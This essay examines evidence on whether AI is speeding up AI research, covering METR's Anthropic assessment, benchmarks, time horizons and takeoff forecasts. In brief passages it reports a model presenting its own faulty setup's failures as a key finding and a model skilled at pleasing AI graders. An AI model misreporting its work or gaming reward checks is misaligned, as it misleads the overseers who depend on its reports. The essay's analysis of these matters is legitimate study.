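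In the largest experiment so far, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on a shared preprint server. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. This suggests that agents can organise themselves tolerably well, and that adding more of them might mostly produce more checking.

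### Choosing what to work on

Researchers often say that the hardest thing to automate is taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. AI has improved greatly since the Georgetown workshop of July 2025, but it is still worst at judgement.

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned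 no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular problem for automating research because a model that can't recognise better work can't learn much from it.

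An AI that scores 82% may save much less than 82% of the work if a person has to read everything it produces and fix the errors. But Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, which Epoch published three weeks apart. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Once a model meets the standard on a task, that task can move from the slow part of the work to the fast part almost immediately.

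*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more direct test of taste. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart. Other researchers would prefer the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%.

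Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the difference could be partly luck, and almost all the other models also scored too close to chance to distinguish from guessing. Newer models have not obviously done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

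There are reasons to be careful with this result. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. That may be too little time to form a considered opinion. The commenter also objected that the model had little room to think and no web search. Fable 5 also agreed with the researchers in 69% of pairs when the two proposals addressed different questions, and comparing such proposals is arguably closer to deciding what to work on.

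More importantly, the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which one worked. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. Both findings could be true, since AI could be bad at guessing what experts like and still be good at guessing what works. If so, taste may be easier to train than it looks, because an AI company has records of how thousands of its own experiments turned out.

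Many people who build research agents still treat judgement as a serious obstacle. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can tell if a method is sound before anyone spends money on it. They call this judgement a fundamental bottleneck, since agents that can't screen out unsound methods could produce flawed research on a larger scale.

### When trial and error is enough

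Research taste matters less when ideas take little time and compute to test. The clearest example is an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the scores with each other. Training a model took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents had up to 48 hours.

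For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better or worse.

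The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. But the improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were not just tricks for raising the score.

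People made the most important judgements before the agents began, when they chose the ten problems and several ways of measuring each one. The choice of measures mattered because agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to others.

The number of chips and the time each trial takes probably explain much of the difference between these agents' success and the poor scores on TASTE. Suppose one idea in 100 works, but someone with good taste can pick ideas that work one time in ten. If a trial takes half an hour on one chip, an agent with no taste needs only about 50 hours of chip time to find a good idea. If a trial takes 1,000 chips for a week, the same agent needs those chips for nearly two years, while the person with taste needs them for ten weeks. How much judgement AI needs therefore depends partly on how large useful experiments have to be, which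 is unresolved and is also why the estimates of the compute bottleneck differed.

### Three months of training

Some work takes a long time even when everybody knows what to do. The main example in AI is training. Runs for frontier models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A run is a very long series of small adjustments. Because each one starts from the numbers the previous one produced, adding chips shortens a run only up to a point.

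If every round of improvement needed a new three-month training run, there could be at most four rounds a year, even if AI did all the thinking between runs instantly. Making ten years of progress in one year would then require each new model to add two and a half years' worth. A long minimum generation time, in Ord's sense, therefore allows very fast progress, but only in a few large jumps.

Developers can partly get around the limit by improving a model they already have. Post-training takes less time than pretraining, and they can also give the model better tools or let it think for longer. Each upgraded version can help with the next upgrade. It is unclear how much developers can improve one pretrained model before they need to replace it.

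They can also make training more efficient, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing. If a new method is four times as efficient, a company could train the same model in about three weeks instead of three months, or train for the full three months and get the benefit of four times as much computing. It could also train for about six weeks and get the benefit of twice as much. Any part of the gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so efficiency has to rise very quickly for models to become much better while training runs become much shorter.

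Recent releases suggest that the three-month figure is not a hard limit on useful progress. Claude Fable 5 was the best model on TASTE in August 2026. Epoch was testing Fable 5.1 in October, and by mid-November it had tested Fable 5.2, with much better results. This pattern is only suggestive, because version numbers don't show how a company made a model and companies can run several projects at once. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has direct evidence of how much slow processes would limit progress, and that it is unclear how much the workarounds can help.

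### Data, and answers that a computer can check

Pretraining depends heavily on text from the internet, and people don't write it fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply will be too small to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have also paid experts to write examples of good work, but this stops being useful once a model is better than the experts.

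Reinforcement learning eases the data shortage where a program can check the answers, because the model makes its own training data. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 100 attempts and tries 1,000 times, the developer gets about ten correct solutions that no person had to write. These automatic checks, which researchers call verifiable rewards, supply information the model didn't have, namely which of its attempts were right.

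The method has two weaknesses. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so the problems can't be too far beyond its current ability. And if the check accepts bad answers, the model will learn to produce them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, but training on imperfect checks would cause this sort of fault.

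The data limit therefore matters more in some fields than in others. In biology, testing an idea can take weeks in a laboratory, and the result may still be ambiguous. AI research is much less constrained, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improved. Each experiment also produces new data about what works. A shortage of internet text could slow progress towards AI that is good at everything without much slowing progress towards AI that is good at AI research.

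### Is mathematics a preview?

Mathematics is the best example of how quickly AI can improve where answers can be checked. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, traces the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and a year later they achieved a gold-medal result at the Olympiad.

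In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company's proof about the equations of fluid flow followed in September. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found that proof in 88 hours. One agent would have needed roughly a century of continuous work to match those hours, so at least some difficult research can be divided among many agents. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics.

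*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, for less than $3 each.

In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord objects that there is more to mathematics than proof. He sees "very little evidence" so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion for AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and they value a proof largely for the ideas in it. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain it. Patel argues that testing thousands of possible improvements would therefore be an excellent way to improve AI, even though a similar approach would be a poor way to do mathematics.

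He adds that progress in AI over the past decade and a half has needed little new theory. One of his examples is the transformer, published in 2017. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. In mathematics, AI is already good at connecting known ideas from different fields.

Patel is probably right about what the companies want, but he makes AI research sound easier to check than it is. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, but testing a new training method gives a noisy result on one model at one size, and the method may fail on a larger one. Finding out for certain can take many chips running for weeks. AI research also includes goals that nobody knows how to score, such as keeping a model honest in situations its developers didn't foresee.

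Owen and Bye (2026) ran the one fairly direct test of Patel's argument in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent frontier models to find a training method as good as one that people had just published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The goal was measurable, and the models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

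This is only one method, and a published success is harder to beat than the untested ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Together, the two results suggest that agents in 2026 were good at finding many modest improvements to a score and much worse at inventing a new technique. A loop could still run on modest improvements but would depend on people for the occasional large one.

AI's low scores on research judgement in 2026 are weak evidence that it will still score low in 2028. In mathematics, it went from the school Olympiad to a million-dollar problem in about 14 months. Few people who had seen its scores in early 2025 would have expected that. The best reason to expect slower progress in research judgement is that much of the improvement in mathematics came from quick, reliable checks, while it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking.

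## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, perhaps by a lot. The strongest evidence comes from an outside investigation, but only part of it is public. Companies also publish figures on how much code AI writes and how much research it leads. These figures are easier to inspect, but an engineer can produce far more code without producing a better model much sooner.

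### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

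The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which lets researchers compare new models with old ones even after the old tests become too easy. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts only for the noise in one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. The result can depend heavily on which models an analyst counts. Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways for its own acceleration tests. One keeps only models that beat every earlier model, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from three companies.

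The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration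 over the next year.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that this estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. AI is better at those than at open-ended work, so open-ended work may have sped up less.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not give the numbers. The report also leaves out METR's reasons for the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

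METR's own access was also limited. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's other disclosures. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

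None of this suggests that METR invented its result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its staff saw more of a leading laboratory's internal data than any outside group had before, and they had not expected a large acceleration. But outsiders can examine only the index, which is the weaker part of the case. The rest is expert testimony, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

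### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Overall AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, and so improve three times as fast, to double the total to four. If software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

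Better software in turn needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, the case in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it three times as fast takes nine times the labour. These are the results for a range of speed-ups, if software and compute used to contribute equally and experiment compute stays on its old path:

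| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

Cotra estimates the required speed-up at about four to nine times, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She then raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. With a tenfold speed-up in this sense, it is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is much more useful than a tenfold increase in staff.

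Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to her estimate. The agreement supports her estimate less than it seems to, because the model has enough adjustable assumptions to fit a wide range of answers and staff estimates of this kind have a poor record.

### More code, and AI that leads the work

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The filing also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise, measured against a different period, and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

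One reason is that writing code is only part of research. If it used to take 40% of an engineer's time, an invented figure, and AI made it 45 times faster, all of the engineer's work together would go about 1.6 times faster. Extra code is also worth less, because when code takes little effort to write, people write programs they would once have skipped. Suppose an engineer's tenth program is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. Then 450 programs would be worth only about 2.3 times as much as 10. AI may also write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

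Even so, the code figures are evidence of change. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review work they used to do themselves, and a company would be unlikely to let AI write nearly all of its code if the code were useless. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported two other Anthropic measurements that are better evidence of the quality of the work. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. When Anthropic asked successive models to make a piece of training code run faster, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. However, speeding up a fixed program is a goal with unusually easy scoring, so the second result probably makes the models look more capable than they are.

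The closest measure of this is the share of AI research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so a change in how the models grade could look like a change in the research. But such a large increase in six months is hard to attribute to grading alone.

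AI could also do a quarter of the work without adding a quarter of the value, because it probably takes over the easiest projects first, and the hardest ones may determine when the next model is ready. Conversely, AI could add a great deal by helping people with the projects they lead, even if it led none itself.

### Developers who thought they were faster

An earlier METR trial gives the best reason to distrust what technical workers report about their productivity. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

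The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI. The developers mostly used models from early 2025, and they worked on large projects they already knew well, where AI had the least to add. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) said that newer models seemed to be speeding developers up.

The follow-up also had a problem with its method. A randomised trial needs developers who are willing to do some of their work without AI, and by 2026 many were not. If those who rely on AI most don't take part, or withhold the tasks where it would help them most, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps. No randomised trial has yet measured a speed-up anywhere near tenfold, and such trials may now be very difficult to run.

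Surveys inside AI companies also have faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months' work on the tools around it.

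In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked what the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported could mean. One interpretation is that AI helps the company as much as if its technical employees had no AI but could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought a gain of that size was very unlikely, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

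Around the same time, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's assessment later in the year is more persuasive than another staff survey would have been, because it started from how quickly the models improved, which does not depend on how fast anyone felt they were working.

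### Time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the model the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon may need only minutes for tasks that take skilled people two hours.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time had a horizon of just under an hour. METR revised its tests in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon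 of about 12 hours.

The measure becomes less reliable as the models improve. If time horizons had kept doubling every three and a half months from Opus 4.6's, they would have reached nearly 90 hours by December. To measure that, METR would need many tasks that take an expert two weeks or more, and would have to pay people to do them. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

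The choice of tasks makes a large difference. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at just under three hours on the older set of tasks and almost four on the newer one. The required reliability matters even more. Opus 4.6's result falls from 12 hours at a 50% success rate to an hour and ten minutes at 80%. A company can accept a 50% success rate when the result is easy to check, but not when a hidden error could ruin a month of training.

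Time horizons also don't show why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster pace to reinforcement learning, and so expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies at first used little compute for this training, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, the faster trend would come from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of compute, and could have happened without AI speeding up research.

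### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any post-training, so reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures despite the help they might give competitors because he wants companies to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety standards.

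Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as it usually does, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

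The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation than a sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's research, so it would be a mistake to conclude that there was one. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people made the improvements at a normal pace, but OpenAI couldn't use them until it solved its pretraining problem, after which it quickly trained larger models with the chips it had accumulated. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation in its analysis and that its main chart leads readers to ignore it.

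gw does not claim that the explanation is certainly right, but it fits the timing well. If it is right, the slow years before 2026 were unusually slow, and some of the later drop is catching up. Pachocki's own forecast also suggests that the largest effects of AI on pretraining have yet to arrive. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, to which AI itself contributes, could come as early as 2027.

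Loss is also a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time, but he warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

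The two kinds of measurement also give different pictures of 2026. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, the MCI, did not. METR offered a possible reason on 5 December, in a research note it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem. A model with an unremarkable loss could do well on the indices if it uses long reasoning well, and one with an excellent loss could have disappointing scores if it uses long reasoning poorly.

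### What else could explain the acceleration?

Reinforcement learning could explain some of Anthropic's faster progress, just as it might explain the time horizons. METR was in a good position to notice this effect because it had access to the company's data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025 but that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having started the acceleration and AI having kept it going. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the relevant data.

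The apparent acceleration is much harder to attribute to a single unusually large model once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that a chart of public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

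dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a mixture of the two, a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, still fits the data quite well. Whether the faster pace continues matters more than whether the acceleration is 1.9 or 1.63, and a year of scores from a handful of models can't establish that it will.

Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. An early outside guess for Mythos Preview was about 10^27, which would have made compute an obvious explanation for the jump, but Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. This supports METR's view that training compute did not cause the jump, although Kaplan's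 figures come from Anthropic itself.

### Who gets credit for the experiments?

The best objection to the 80% figure concerns the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute for research probably did grow faster.

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and a company that gave them no more chips would waste much of the benefit. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

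labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the price of compute stays the same, the most profitable response is to increase research compute by the same factor as labour. Labour would then account for 55% of the extra progress and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR attributes to AI is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% and compute for 36%, and the remaining 20% is unexplained.

Some of what Anthropic's researchers told METR supports this. One said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said code was no longer a bottleneck, but ideas and compute still were.

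The argument depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute for research. The company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and the cost may rise steeply. Tadepalli calculates that AI would still account for 80% of the credit if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, but he doubts that it rises that steeply. The 80% figure could also hold if Anthropic had been slow to move its chips, but only if it had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli thinks AI companies watch their compute far too closely for that.

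METR may have meant something slightly different. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI made them easy to set up, AI can reasonably be credited with the progress they produced. Tadepalli considers this reading plausible, but it changes what the result implies for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which a company can't respond to better AI by giving its researchers more chips.

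Cotra's calculation also changes if research compute grows in proportion to AI's help. Software progress then rises in the same proportion, so a threefold gain for researchers makes software improve three times as fast. In the simple version of the calculation, that doubles overall progress. If experiment compute stayed on its old path, doubling overall progress would take a ninefold gain. A threefold gain is easier to reconcile with METR's survey, in which technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

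### Benchmarks, and a company going public

Every estimate based on AECI could be wrong if Anthropic has become better at preparing its models for tests. Even without cheating, a company can train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and the scores may then rise faster than the model's usefulness. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The best models answer nearly everything correctly, so the score depends on fewer and fewer hard questions.

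Faster revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster, although revenue has the advantage over benchmarks of reflecting what customers will pay for. Todd calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the combined growth rate could rise like this even if neither of the two main companies grew faster. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

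Anthropic released its June figures on code shortly after it filed to go public, as Tom's Hardware noted, and nobody had audited them. Investors would presumably like to hear that a company's products help it build better ones, which is another reason to give the figures little weight until someone outside the company has checked them.

In this case, however, Anthropic's public claim was more modest than METR's conclusion. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly under two, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the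 indicators in that version.

Anthropic had a reason to prefer a lower number, since a doubling is close to the point at which AI-driven progress counts as a warning sign under its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Because Anthropic had incentives in both directions, it is hard to guess which way its numbers are biased.

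### Is the loop getting stronger?

A twofold acceleration is evidence that AI can do useful research, but an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment strongly supports earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately supports the view that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

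He divides the loop into three links. Better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more total research effort despite scarce compute, and more effort has to produce better AI. He has become much more confident about the first link, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful labour. He has changed his mind only slightly about the third. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve than he had expected.

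Davidson's view of the middle link depends on what happened to Anthropic's research compute. He argues that labour sped up while compute did not, and that progress still went about twice as fast. If so, the assessment rules out the strictest version of the compute objection, in which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its research compute, the assessment is much weaker evidence that labour can make up for scarce chips. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow the loop later.

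This disagreement should be easier to resolve than most in the field, because Anthropic knows how many chips its researchers used each month. In September, the company proposed measuring compute allocation, among other things, and published a first snapshot. One snapshot can't show growth, but regular snapshots that separated experiments from final training runs would show whether the extra progress had required extra chips.

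## How likely is a fast takeoff by 2036?

Someone could reasonably put the chance of a fast takeoff by the end of 2036 at 5% or at 50%. In autumn 2026, most of the forecasters who follow the subject closely expected AI to be able to do AI research within a few years, but disagreed about how much that would speed up progress. Many had also just changed their minds, largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

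### How the AI Futures Project makes a forecast

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones mostly by what an AI company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI so good that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than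 top human experts at virtually all tasks, and many other forecasters would call it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence.

Next, the group needs a measure that rises towards a milestone. At first it used METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that the time horizon doubled every four months, and that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of an hour and ten minutes at that success rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double almost 11 times. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take until about September 2029. Kokotajlo's own median was earlier, mid-2028, because in the full model the doubling time can also get shorter.

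By August the group preferred a different measure, how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1 over the normal speed of 1, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which again gives spring 2028.

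The model then adds the feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more coding labour and, later, better judgement about which experiments to run. The group runs the model many times with values drawn from each author's ranges, which produces a spread of dates. Since August the model has also included the time it takes to train a new system before anyone can use an improvement. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time.

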